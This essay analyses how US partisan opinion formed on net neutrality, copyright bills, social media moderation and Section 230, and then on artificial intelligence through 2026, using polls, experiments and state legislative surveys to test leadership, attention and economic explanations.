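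Politicians and regulators divided almost completely by party. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone and cable companies, has five members, and no more than three can belong to one party. In November 2014 President Obama publicly asked the FCC for strict net neutrality rules. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who was about to run for president, called net neutrality "Obamacare for the Internet". The FCC's three Democrats outvoted its two Republicans to adopt the rules in February 2015. In December 2017, under President Trump, three Republicans outvoted two Democrats to repeal them.

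In May 2018 the Senate voted by 52 to 47 to undo the repeal, according to the American Action Forum, a centre-right group that opposed the rules. All 49 senators on the Democratic side voted in favour, as did 3 of the 50 Republicans who voted, a gap of 94 percentage points. The House did not act on the measure. The FCC restored the rules in 2024, again on a party-line vote, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

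Voters were much less divided. The table uses HuffPost's *Americans Kind Of Support Net Neutrality*, a YouGov survey, Morning Consult's *Poll Shows Broad, Bipartisan Support for Net Neutrality Rules* (2017) and three polls by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. Two of the Maryland polls appear in *Overwhelming Bipartisan Majority Opposes Repealing Net Neutrality* and *Overwhelming Bipartisan Public Opposition to Repealing Net Neutrality Persists*, and the program published the third in 2022.

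| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost, 2014 | Want more regulation of internet providers | 31% | 6% | 25 points |
| YouGov, 2015 | Support the FCC's decision to adopt the rules | 50% | 28% | 22 points |
| Morning Consult, June 2017 | Support rules against blocking, slowing or favouring content | 61% | 59% | 2 points |
| Maryland, December 2017 | Oppose repealing the rules | 89% | 75% | 14 points |
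| Maryland, April 2018 | Oppose repealing the rules | 90% | 82% | 8 points |
| Maryland, 2022 | Favour bringing the rules back | 82% | 65% | 17 points |

The partisan gap was widest when questions mentioned regulation or the FCC, and almost disappeared when they described what the rules would forbid. Most Republican voters therefore liked what the rules did, but not always the idea of the government imposing them. In the YouGov survey, more Republicans opposed the FCC's decision (37%) than supported it (28%). The Maryland polls found large Republican majorities for the rules partly because people first read a briefing and arguments from both sides, which few voters had done on their own.

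Two University of Delaware surveys measured public opinion roughly before and after party leaders took sides. The first ended about two weeks before Obama's statement in 2014, and the second took place a year later. In the first, 81% of adults opposed fast lanes, with no significant difference between the parties. In the second, 71% were opposed, and Republicans had become more willing than Democrats to let companies charge for speed, according to the university's *National survey shows public still opposes Internet 'fast lanes'* (2015). The political scientist Brendan Nyhan had predicted in 2014 that voters would divide as they heard the parties' positions.

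The resulting divide was modest. Brewer, Young and colleagues (2018), in *Seize Your Moment, My Lovely Trolls*, analysed how strongly 542 internet users in the second survey favoured "government regulations to achieve net neutrality", on a scale from 0 to 3. Each step towards the Republicans on a seven-point party scale lowered support by 0.05, and each step towards conservatism on a five-point scale lowered it by 0.09. For a very conservative strong Republican and a very liberal strong Democrat who were otherwise alike, the difference would be:

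6 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.09 = 0.66

That is about a fifth of the scale. The true difference was probably larger, because the analysis controlled for how often people watched Fox News, one way Republicans learn their party's position. In 2014 and 2015, 35% of Fox's stories on net neutrality were mainly against it and 10% mainly in favour. Regular viewers were less supportive of the rules, even after accounting for their party and ideology.

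### Why most Republican voters did not follow their leaders

Voters don't always divide when their leaders do. The parties' leaders fought over net neutrality for about a decade without their voters dividing over it. Voters didn't divide over GM food labels either, but that dispute lasted only about a year.

Net neutrality received little news coverage. Benton Institute's *How Much Popular Support Does Net Neutrality Really Have?* cites a Pew count in which only 25 of 2,820 programmes on eight television news channels in early 2014 mentioned the term. Six of those were on Al Jazeera America, which few people watched. Brewer and colleagues report that 45% of adults had heard nothing about the proposed rules in October 2014, and 39% a year later. By December 2017 two-thirds said they had heard of net neutrality, according to HuffPost, but people can know the term without knowing which party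 supports it.

The simplified version of Zaller's model indicates how much this could matter. With 25 messages from each party's leaders, the gap was 40 points among attentive people and 4 points among inattentive people. If only one message from each party gets through, the gap is:

Attentive people: 0.64 ÷ (16 + 0.96) = 4 points

Inattentive people: 0.04 ÷ (16 + 0.36) = 0.2 points

An experiment supports the idea that Republicans would have moved further if they had heard their party's position earlier. Kashner and Stalinski (2024), in *Preempting polarization*, recruited 851 Republicans online and showed each of them two sets of material in random order. One described how Democrats had supported net neutrality and Republicans had opposed it. The other consisted of videos with factual arguments for and against it. Participants then divided a 50-cent bonus between themselves and the Electronic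 Frontier Foundation, a charity that campaigns for net neutrality.

Republicans who saw the arguments first gave away 21.6% of the bonus, and those who saw the party positions first gave 14.7%. The second group was also 16 percentage points less likely to find an argument for net neutrality the more convincing one. The difference in support remained in a follow-up several weeks later. When Kashner and Stalinski repeated the experiment with 841 Democrats, the order had no detectable effect on donations, perhaps because most Democrats liked net neutrality anyway. The two Republican groups' donations differed by only about 3 cents, so the experiment is better evidence that party cues change how people judge arguments than that they change what people would give up.

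The leadership view can therefore explain net neutrality only if it includes a claim from the attention view, that leaders who disagree will not divide their supporters unless those supporters keep hearing about the disagreement. Testing either view then requires a measure of how much people heard that is separate from the party gap.

The wording effects suggest that values mattered too. A rule against slowing down Netflix does not offend any group's way of life, and Republicans and Democrats are customers of the same cable companies. The gaps between the parties appeared when questions used the phrase "government regulation", which touches on an older disagreement. The split would probably have been wider if Republican leaders had persuaded their supporters to see net neutrality mainly as an expansion of government.

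Economic interests may explain politicians' positions better than voters'. Free Press, which campaigned for the net neutrality rules, contrasts Republican lawmakers with their voters in *New Polling Shows More Overwhelming and Bipartisan Support for Net Neutrality Protections* (2022) and points to lobbying by phone and cable companies. Lobbying alone does not explain why one party sided with those companies and the other with Netflix, since both sides had money. Brewer and colleagues found that people who used streaming services were no more supportive of regulation than other people, although they had the most to lose from fast lanes.

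### Copyright bills that split both parties

Another dispute over the internet cut across the parties. Film studios and record companies wanted Congress to act against foreign websites that offered pirated copies of their work. The Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate, both introduced in 2011, would have let courts order American companies to stop doing business with such sites or linking to them. Lamar Smith, a Texas Republican, sponsored SOPA, and Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, sponsored PIPA. Opponents of the bills included Democrats Ron Wyden and Zoe Lofgren and Republicans Darrell Issa and Rand Paul.

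On 18 January 2012 Wikipedia closed its English-language site for a day in protest, and Google covered its logo with a black box. Millions of people signed petitions or contacted Congress. Senators from both parties who had sponsored PIPA abandoned it, including the Republican Marco Rubio and the Democrat Ben Cardin. The Obama administration had already criticised the bills, and the Republican candidates for president criticised them in a debate on 19 January. Congressional leaders shelved both bills on 20 January. Neither had reached a vote of the full House or Senate, so a party gap cannot be calculated from roll calls.

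The economic view explains this case well. Film companies and technology companies both had a lot at stake and had allies in each party, so the conflict was within the parties rather than between them. The case is harder for the attention view to explain, because politicians of both parties moved in the same direction when the public suddenly became interested. But the attention lasted only a few weeks, and a fair test would need ten years.

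### Content moderation

Companies that run websites moderate content by removing, labelling or hiding users' posts. After the 2016 election, many Democrats thought that false stories and Russian accounts on Facebook and Twitter had helped Trump. The companies began to remove and label more posts, and many Republicans came to believe that they were targeting conservatives.

Since 2018, Pew has tracked opinion on whether social media companies censor political views. The figures come from Fortune's *72% of Americans Say Facebook and Twitter Actively Censor Political Views* (2018), Pew's 2020 survey and Pew Research Center (2024).

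| Year | View | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Social media sites probably censor political views | 85% | 62% | 23 points |
| 2020 | Social media sites probably censor political views | 90% | 59% | 31 points |
| 2024 | Social media sites probably censor political views | 93% | 74% | 19 points |
| 2020 | Social media companies have too much political power | 82% | 63% | 19 points |
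| 2024 | Social media companies have too much political power | 84% | 74% | 10 points |

Most people in both parties distrust the companies, and the gaps between them narrowed between 2020 and 2024 because Democrats became more suspicious. One possible reason is that Elon Musk, who had criticised Twitter's moderation as too strict, bought the company in 2022.

The parties disagreed much more about what the companies should do. In 2020, 73% of Democrats approved of labelling politicians' posts as inaccurate or misleading, while about seven in ten Republicans disapproved (Roll Call, *Republicans dislike social media fact-checking, Democrats welcome it, survey says*, 2020). That gap of more than 40 points is as wide as some of the gaps on climate change. Pew has also asked whether the government should restrict false information online, even if that limits people's freedom. Between 2018 and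 2021, the share saying yes rose from 40% to 65% among Democrats and fell from 37% to 28% among Republicans, widening the gap from 3 points to 37.

The change from 2018 to 2021 fits the leadership view better than anything in the history of net neutrality does. Trump was the most prominent politician in the country, and he attacked the companies repeatedly, especially after Twitter began labelling his posts in May 2020. Twitter and Facebook then suspended his accounts in January 2021. Republican voters could hardly miss his position, and they had reason to feel personally involved because the companies were making decisions about posts by people like them. The pandemic also made the issue more important to Democrats, many of whom thought false claims about COVID-19 were causing deaths.

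### Opposite reasons for the same policy

Leaders of both parties turned against Section 230. Joe Biden said in January 2020, while running for president, that Congress should revoke it. Trump vetoed the annual defence bill that December partly because it did not repeal the law. Biden complained that companies were leaving falsehoods up, while Trump complained that they were taking conservatives' posts down.

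Both men could attack the same law because it usually protects companies from liability both for harmful posts they leave up and for posts they remove. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet called this "power without responsibility" (quoted in WGBH 2018). People on either side could agree with her, but the two sides want the companies to use that power in different ways.

A poll can miss this disagreement completely. Suppose 60% of each party want stricter regulation of social media. Among Democrats, 50% want companies to have to remove more content and 10% want them to have to remove less. Among Republicans, the figures are reversed.

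| View | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want stricter regulation | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Want companies to remove more | 50% | 10% | 40 points |

Politicians who agree that the law should change can still disagree about what the new law should say, and state legislatures have gone in opposite directions. Republican legislatures in Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 to stop large platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint. California's Democratic legislature passed a law in 2022 that required companies to report how they moderate hate speech and disinformation. Courts have blocked many attempts to regulate moderation, and in 2024 the Supreme Court raised serious constitutional doubts about the Texas and Florida laws, according to Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on Social Media Regulation* (2026).

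The companies have since moved towards the Republican position. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, and Trump signed an executive order that month against government pressure on platforms to remove posts. Calvert (2025), in *Pew Survey Shows Growing Skepticism Toward Federal Censorship of Online Speech*, notes that a Pew survey taken soon afterwards found slightly less support for restricting false information online. Calvert opposes such restrictions and welcomes the change, but thinks support is still too high.

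### Laws that both parties support

Congress has agreed more easily on issues that don't involve deciding which political opinions to allow. In 2018 it narrowed websites' Section 230 protection for the first time in years, after the classified advertising site Backpage used the law as a defence against lawsuits over sex trafficking. The House approved the change by 388 to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2.

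The law on TikTok's ownership had support from both parties too. In the first House vote, in March 2024, 197 of 212 Republicans (93%) and 155 of 205 Democrats (76%) voted for it, a gap of 17 points. Supporters argued that the Chinese government could get Americans' data through the app's owner, ByteDance. Trump, who had tried to ban the app in 2020, repeatedly delayed enforcement after he returned to office in 2025. The sale of TikTok's American business was completed on 22 January 2026 and left ByteDance with a 19.9% stake, according to Change Research.

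Children's safety has produced even wider agreement. In July 2024 the Senate voted by 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which would have required platforms to take steps to protect minors from harm. Two Republicans and Wyden voted against it. The House did not vote on it that year, partly because some Republicans feared that regulators would use it to censor conservative views. In 2025 Congress passed a law that requires platforms to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent, including images made with AI, and only two members of the House voted against it. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 9,750 adults in May and June and found that nearly six in ten supported banning children under 16 from social media, with support in both parties.

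Members of both parties also want to narrow or repeal Section 230. A bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill to repeal it in December 2025. Lawfare's *Section 230 Legislation Tracker* lists a narrower bipartisan bill that would let victims sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly host child sexual abuse material. In California, a Democrat and a Republican in the state assembly introduced a resolution on the law in June 2026. Although Democrats control the assembly, the committee analysis of the resolution, *Section 230 Of The Federal Communications Decency Act Of 1996* (2026), cites Clarence Thomas, one of the Supreme Court's most conservative justices, in support of reform. The narrower proposals are more likely to pass, because a full repeal would force the two parties to decide whether platforms should remove more posts or fewer.

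## Artificial intelligence: what Democrats and Republicans think

Voters in both parties distrust social media companies but want opposite things from them. On AI, most supporters of each party want more regulation. The gaps between the parties on AI are mostly smaller than 25 percentage points, about as wide as those on nuclear power and much narrower than those on climate change. Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2021 and 2023, but by the autumn of 2026 Democrats were more worried.

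### How Democrats became the more worried party

Since 2021 Pew has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table shows the share who were more concerned, with each party including people who lean toward it. Most of the figures come from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). The Republican figure for 2021 is an estimate, because Tech Brew (2025) gives only the approximate gap between the parties.

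| Survey | Republicans more concerned than excited | Democrats more concerned than excited | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | about 46% | 31% | about 15 points |
| Summer 2023 | 59% | 46% | 13 points |
| June 2025 | 50% | 51% | 1 point |

Between 2021 and 2023, concern about AI rose by about 13 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. Most of the national rise came between December 2022, when 38% of adults were more concerned than excited, and the summer of 2023, when 52% were, according to Pew Research Center (2026). ChatGPT had just been released, and AI was suddenly in the news. The news coverage seems to have raised concern by similar amounts in both parties, much as the Fukushima accident did with nuclear power.

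Pew's 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn tasks people typically do. Pew later changed the wording, but the national figure moved by only 1 point when Pew first used the new version. The change probably mattered little, although it could have affected the parties differently, as the choice between "global warming" and "climate change" does.

From 2023 to 2025, concern about AI fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 5 among Democrats, while the national figure fell only from 52% to 50%. This period included the 2024 election campaign and the first months of President Trump's second term, in which he championed the AI industry. The timing is consistent with the leadership view, but that view does not fully explain the changes, since concern among Democrats had already risen by 15 points while Joe Biden was president.

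Republicans' greater early concern about AI fits poorly with the identity view, which implies that they would worry less than Democrats about the hazards of an industry. Many Republicans may have been concerned in November 2021 because they associated new technology with the social media companies that had suspended Trump's accounts that January. If so, they worried more about who controlled AI than about AI itself, and their worry would have eased once their own side seemed to be in charge.

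In June 2026 the national figure was 52%, almost the same as three years earlier. But *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that between 2024 and 2026 concern rose from 39% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 56% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64. Young adults lean Democratic, but this contributes very little to a party gap. If people under 30 made up 25% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans, an 8-point difference in opinion between them and everyone else would add less than 1 point to the gap.

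### Confidence depends on who is in power

The parties have also swapped places in their confidence that the government can regulate AI. The table, based on Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), shows the share of each party with little or no confidence.

| Little or no confidence in | Year | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
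| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 70% | 54% | 16 points |
| | 2026 | 61% | 74% | 13 points |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% | 1 point |
| | 2026 | 53% | 65% | 12 points |

In 2024, Republicans were 16 points more doubtful than Democrats about the federal government's ability to regulate AI. By February 2026, Democrats were 13 points more doubtful, a swing of 29 points. The obvious cause is that a Republican had replaced a Democrat as president. Yet early in 2026, Fox News reported that 63% of all voters lacked faith in the government's ability to regulate AI, about the same share as in every year since 2023.

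The pattern is similar when people judge foreign governments. Anderson and Bishop report a March 2025 survey in which 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. For the European Union the figures were 33% and 54%, so more Democrats trusted the EU than their own country. Large majorities of both parties distrusted China. These answers mostly reflect opinions of governments, and those about the United States will probably reverse again under a Democratic president.

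The change of president less directly explains the growing gap between the parties' confidence in companies. The national share with little confidence in companies was 59% in both years, because rising doubt among Democrats offset falling doubt among Republicans. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) suggests that Republican trust may already have peaked. The share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026. This was the largest drop of any political group, although Republicans were still the most trusting.

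### Whether the gap widened during 2026

Several pollsters asked in 2026 whether AI was developing too quickly. YouGov asked at the end of May (YouGov, 2026) and again in July. The September figures are from a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) summarises that poll.

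| Poll | Democrats who say too fast | Republicans who say too fast | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May–June | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| YouGov, July | 68% | 56% | 12 points |
| AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

The September gap is too large to be due to chance. If each party made up about 40% of the sample, the margin of error on the gap would be 6 or 7 points. It is less certain that the gap widened over the summer. Even with 500 supporters of each party in every poll, chance alone could move the gap by about 8 points from one YouGov poll to the next. AP-NORC and YouGov also use different samples and wordings.

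An Economist/YouGov poll on 18–21 September also found Democrats more worried than Republicans, with 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). These figures count only the strongest answer, on which the parties can differ even when most people in both are worried, so the 24-point gap does not mean that most Republicans think AI is safe. Both September polls came shortly after leading AI executives had called for a slowdown and Trump had rejected the idea. Republicans may have taken his response as a cue to worry less, as the leadership view predicts, but two polls taken within ten days of each other cannot establish that they did.

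Republican opinion also seems to be easily moved. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) measures net favourability, the share with a favourable view of AI minus the share with an unfavourable one. Among Republicans it was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September 2026 and +15 in early October, shortly after Trump hosted AI executives at the White House. Part of this movement may be noise, because with 400 Republicans in each survey, chance could shift the figure by about 13 points from one survey to the next. The executive order that Trump signed at the event can hardly have persuaded many people directly, since 59% of Americans had heard little or nothing about it.

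### Regulation and human control

Majorities of both parties want more regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Democrats surveyed who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 77% in spring 2026 to 80% in the summer, while the share of Republicans rose from 53% to 58%. According to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates regulation, found that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans favoured a formal government review of the most advanced models before their wide release.

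Majorities of both parties favor regulating AI, and pollsters often describe such results as bipartisan. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), the research analyst Shawn Patterson says that "The demand for regulation is not a partisan issue." But the gap between the parties was 24 points in that survey and 22 in the next one. It was only 12 points on the AI Policy Institute's question, which described a specific rule. If this is the same wording effect as on net neutrality, a politician who wants Republican support for a rule would do better to describe what it does than to call for regulation.

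The parties are closest on keeping AI under human control. About eight in ten adults, including similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, told AP-NORC that this should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on matters such as hiring, loans or parole without human supervision. With national support that low, two parties of equal size could be at most 20 points apart.

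Democrats and Republicans who agree on the goal can still disagree about how to achieve it. A Democrat may want a regulator to keep AI under human control, while a Republican may want an American company to do it before a Chinese one builds something more dangerous. Both would give the same answer to the AP-NORC question.

### Where the parties differ most

Annenberg also asked people what effect AI would have on various parts of life over the next ten years. The table shows the share of each party that expected a negative effect. It asked about jobs, the environment, education, online news, children and privacy in the summer of 2026, and about the other topics in the spring.

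| Expect AI to have a negative effect on | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the environment | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| Jobs | 66% | 50% | 16 points |
| The economy | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
| Household utility costs | 45% | 31% | 14 points |
| Education and skills | 46% | 33% | 13 points |
| The accuracy of online news | 57% | 45% | 12 points |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 57% | 9 points |
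| Privacy and data security | 74% | 65% | 9 points |
| US competition with China | 47% | 40% | 7 points |
| Medical research | 17% | 13% | 4 points |

The gaps are widest on the environment, where the parties were already most divided, and narrow on medicine, privacy and children's safety, where they had been less divided. In the AP-NORC poll, too, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call minimising environmental harm a high priority. This pattern supports the suggestion by Schmidt, Carmines and Sniderman that people treat a new question as part of a subject on which they have already taken sides. Polls on GM food showed the same pattern, but weakly.

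In the summer survey, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected AI's overall effect on the country to be negative. That 5-point gap is smaller than almost all the gaps on particular subjects, perhaps because people in both parties weigh expected harms against benefits such as medical discoveries. Party may therefore matter more as debate moves from AI in general to electricity, jobs and pollution. Age already matters more than party on the environment, where 67% of adults under 30 and 35% of those over 64 expect harm. *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026), which uses a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in October, also finds that young adults account for a recent rise in environmental concern.

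Opposition to building data centres nearby grew in both parties between the spring and summer surveys, an exception to the idea that the parties always move apart on environmental issues. It rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, narrowing the gap from 18 points to 15. Republican opposition grew faster even though Trump wanted the centres built quickly. More than nine in ten participants in the summer survey had also answered the spring one, so the national rise of 12 points is hard to attribute to a change in who took part. People can judge a project planned near their homes without help from party leaders, and they may be thinking of their own electricity bills.

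Concern about competition with China divides the parties. In an AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call competing with other countries and growing the economy highly important (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In a September Politico poll, 63% of people saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk. Trump's voters gave particular weight to staying ahead (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

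A Fox News poll in December 2025 had seemed to show the opposite. Eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep the United States ahead of countries like China. Majorities in every group favored caution, although Democrats were more cautious than Republicans. The wording of the Politico question included falling behind as a consequence of caution. Republican politicians who want fast development therefore have good reason to talk about China rather than speed for its own sake.

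The small party gap Annenberg found on China is consistent with this. Annenberg asked whether AI would have a positive or negative effect on "U.S. competition with China", and respondents could have taken a positive effect to mean either an American lead or less rivalry. Three in ten were not sure. The parties seem to disagree more about how much to sacrifice to win the contest with China than about how AI will affect it.

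### Which party people trust on AI

Neither party has become the one voters trust more on AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, as reported by The Washington Times (2026), most either thought neither party would handle AI well or saw no difference between them. The exact percentages in the table come from Ranked Brief's *America Uses AI But Doesn't Trust It*.

| Poll in 2026 | Trust Democrats more | Trust Republicans more | Neither, both equally or unsure |
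|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News, February–March | 19% | 20% | 57% |
| AP-NORC, September | 23% | 21% | 56% |
| Navigator, October | 32% | 23% | 44% |

Navigator found a 9-point Democratic lead where the other two polls found a tie, but much of the difference probably comes from the answers each poll offered. In the AP-NORC poll, about 17% of people trusted both parties equally, an answer that Navigator's figures leave no room for. Navigator's figures are higher than AP-NORC's by 9 points for Democrats, 2 for Republicans and 5 for neither or unsure, which together nearly equal the missing 17%. Navigator also asked about "Trump and Republicans", and only about a third of Americans approve of Trump's handling of AI, so naming him may have lost his party some undecided respondents.

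Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also gives the Democrats a significant advantage, in a September survey of 1,074 likely voters. Rasmussen's results often favour Republicans, while Navigator is a progressive project, so partisan slant is not a good explanation for their agreement. Likely voters may have clearer views about the parties than the adults in the AP-NORC sample. The safest reading is that Democrats have a small lead among people willing to choose between the parties.

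That lead is weak because many people trust neither party on AI or are unsure. Only about half of each party's supporters told AP-NORC that their own party would handle AI better, and about three in ten in each trusted neither. In Navigator's survey, 44% trusted neither party or were unsure on AI, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy and 20% on immigration. Trump's poor rating has not helped the Democrats much. AP-NORC found that 67% of adults disapproved of how he was dealing with AI, but fewer than a quarter preferred the Democratic Party on the issue.

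The gap between the parties is far wider when a question names politicians. Annenberg asked in the spring whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done a better job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would, a gap of 65 points, compared with 24 points in the same survey on whether the government had done too little. AI regulation still had the smallest gap of the eight issues, while immigration, inflation and the economy had gaps of 75 or 76 points. Levendusky, who wrote *The Partisan Sort*, takes this as a sign that either party could still win the public over. The result also suggests that AI could quickly become more partisan if voters came to think of it as a question about Trump.

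### Using AI at work

Democrats use AI at work somewhat more than Republicans do, but the reason seems to be the kind of work they do. In *The Politics of AI*, Bloom and Makridis (2026) analysed Gallup surveys of American workers. In the first quarter of 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work. Among workers with the same level of education, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Among those who also worked in the same occupations and industries, Republicans were slightly more likely to use AI.

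The rule for two groups shows how education can produce a gap of this size without any political difference in attitudes to AI. Suppose 45% of graduates and 20% of other workers use AI frequently, whatever their party, and graduates make up 55% of Democratic workers and 35% of Republican workers. Then:

party gap = 25 points × 0.2 = 5 points

Outside work, Democrats and Republicans use AI about equally often. In Annenberg's summer survey, 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans had not used it in the past month, and similar shares of each used it almost every day. Only 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54% of non-users. That 25-point gap is five times the gap between the parties on the same question, but it does not produce a gap between them because they use AI equally often. The survey cannot show whether using AI reassures people or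 whether people who dislike it avoid it.

Fear of losing work is harder to explain by occupation. Bloom and Makridis found no detectable difference between the parties in the perceived risk of losing a job to AI through 2025, but by early 2026 there was a gap of 4.2 points that education and occupation did not explain. At about the same time, Annenberg found a larger gap in worry, with 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. This gap may be wider because people can worry about something they think is unlikely. Most people in both parties expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, so they differ mainly in how much they feel their own jobs are threatened.

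### Beliefs about who wins and loses

Beliefs about AI's economic effects could become the basis of a lasting division. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by Sophie Borwein and colleagues, surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians on how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. The researchers then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people who answer many questions in similar ways, without sorting them in advance by age, income or party (Dolan 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*).

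The method sorted people into four groups. One expected AI to help workers and bring consumers cheaper and better products. Another expected companies to use it to replace people and save money, and thought consumers would lose too. These beliefs strongly predicted what people wanted the government to do. Those who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that would slow or stop job losses, such as restrictions on businesses. Optimists preferred policies that would help workers adapt, such as retraining and education spending.

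The beliefs also lined up with people's existing politics. Borwein and her colleagues conclude that politicians could easily exploit the division, and Dolan goes further, writing that attitudes are becoming polarised. But one survey cannot show a change over time. It also cannot separate people who disliked AI because of their party from people whose jobs or education had shaped both their politics and their view of AI, as Bloom and Makridis found with use at work. The difference in preferred policies is the more useful result. Someone who wants to ban a product and someone who wants to retrain the people it displaces would give the same answer to a poll that asked only whether the government had done too little.

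Canada and the United States have similar economies, so the study is weak evidence about countries with different welfare systems or more parties. Americans seem unusually worried about AI. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, note that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew has asked about it. The technology is much the same everywhere, so differences in concern must have other causes, such as the news people read, their trust in government or their hopes for the economy. A country's overall level of concern does not show whether its parties disagree, as the American figures from 2023 to 2025 illustrate.

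### Company reputations

Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree about the companies that make AI. In an annual ranking of the reputations of 100 highly visible American brands, published by Axios and the polling firm Harris, OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for other companies, including Nvidia, Meta and X. These gaps are in points on a reputation score, not percentages of people, so they cannot be compared with the party gaps on climate change or nuclear power.

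Anthropic is the exception, with scores from the two parties that differ by only 1 point. It ranks 15th overall, while OpenAI ranks 68th. Earlier in 2026 it had angered the Trump administration by refusing to remove safeguards against the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If people judge AI companies partly by their relations with the president, a public quarrel with him should make a company less popular with Republicans and more popular with Democrats than its competitors are. Anthropic's scores fit that pattern, but one company is weak evidence, and its products or publicity may appeal to both parties for other reasons.

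Few people probably follow these disputes closely. Navigator found that 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and 83% with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Elon Musk, the much better-known owner of X, had a net favourability of −20 points among all Americans but +31 among Republicans. Years of openly partisan politics have made him a party cue himself. Even among Republicans, more people view Mark Zuckerberg of Meta unfavourably than favourably, although Meta has moved closer to their party's position on content moderation.

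John Gerzema, the chief executive of Harris, says that the big technology companies in its poll had leaned left for a decade and that the AI companies other than Anthropic have now shifted to the right. In the same survey, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, while 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their own career opportunities and wages. Both gaps are under 10 points, so views of AI itself have divided less clearly by party than views of OpenAI or Musk.

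## Artificial intelligence: what politicians, companies and donors are doing

Majorities of both parties want more regulation of AI, and the gap between them is moderate. If the leadership view is right, the gap will become wide only when Democratic and Republican leaders take clear and opposite sides. National politicians have moved in that direction since 2023, but both parties are seriously divided internally, and AI companies and investors have spent money to elect candidates from both.

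### How the first state laws won support from both parties

State legislators regulated AI before Congress did, and at first the parties often agreed. To study how this happened, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (*How New Issues Become Polarized*, 2026) emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states completed it. They also traced how four laws passed in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

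The legislators mostly agreed about AI's general risks and its everyday uses. They disagreed about policing, weapons and how formal the rules should be.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
| The risks of self-driving vehicles outweigh the benefits | 28% | 31% | 3 points |
| The risks of personalised recommendations outweigh the benefits | 53% | 48% | 5 points |
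| Formal government regulation is better than looser oversight | 67% | 38% | 29 points |
| The risks of police use outweigh the benefits | 51% | 18% | 33 points |
| The risks of autonomous weapons outweigh the benefits | 65% | 29% | 36 points |

Only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans answered, so chance could produce a gap between the parties of up to about 18 points. The three widest gaps are larger than that. But only 2% of legislators replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

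Jacobson and her colleagues identify four "partisan triggers" that can turn agreement into a fight between the parties: how politicians define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who takes part in the debate, and which policy field the issue falls under. An example of all four is Idaho's 2019 law on software that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial.

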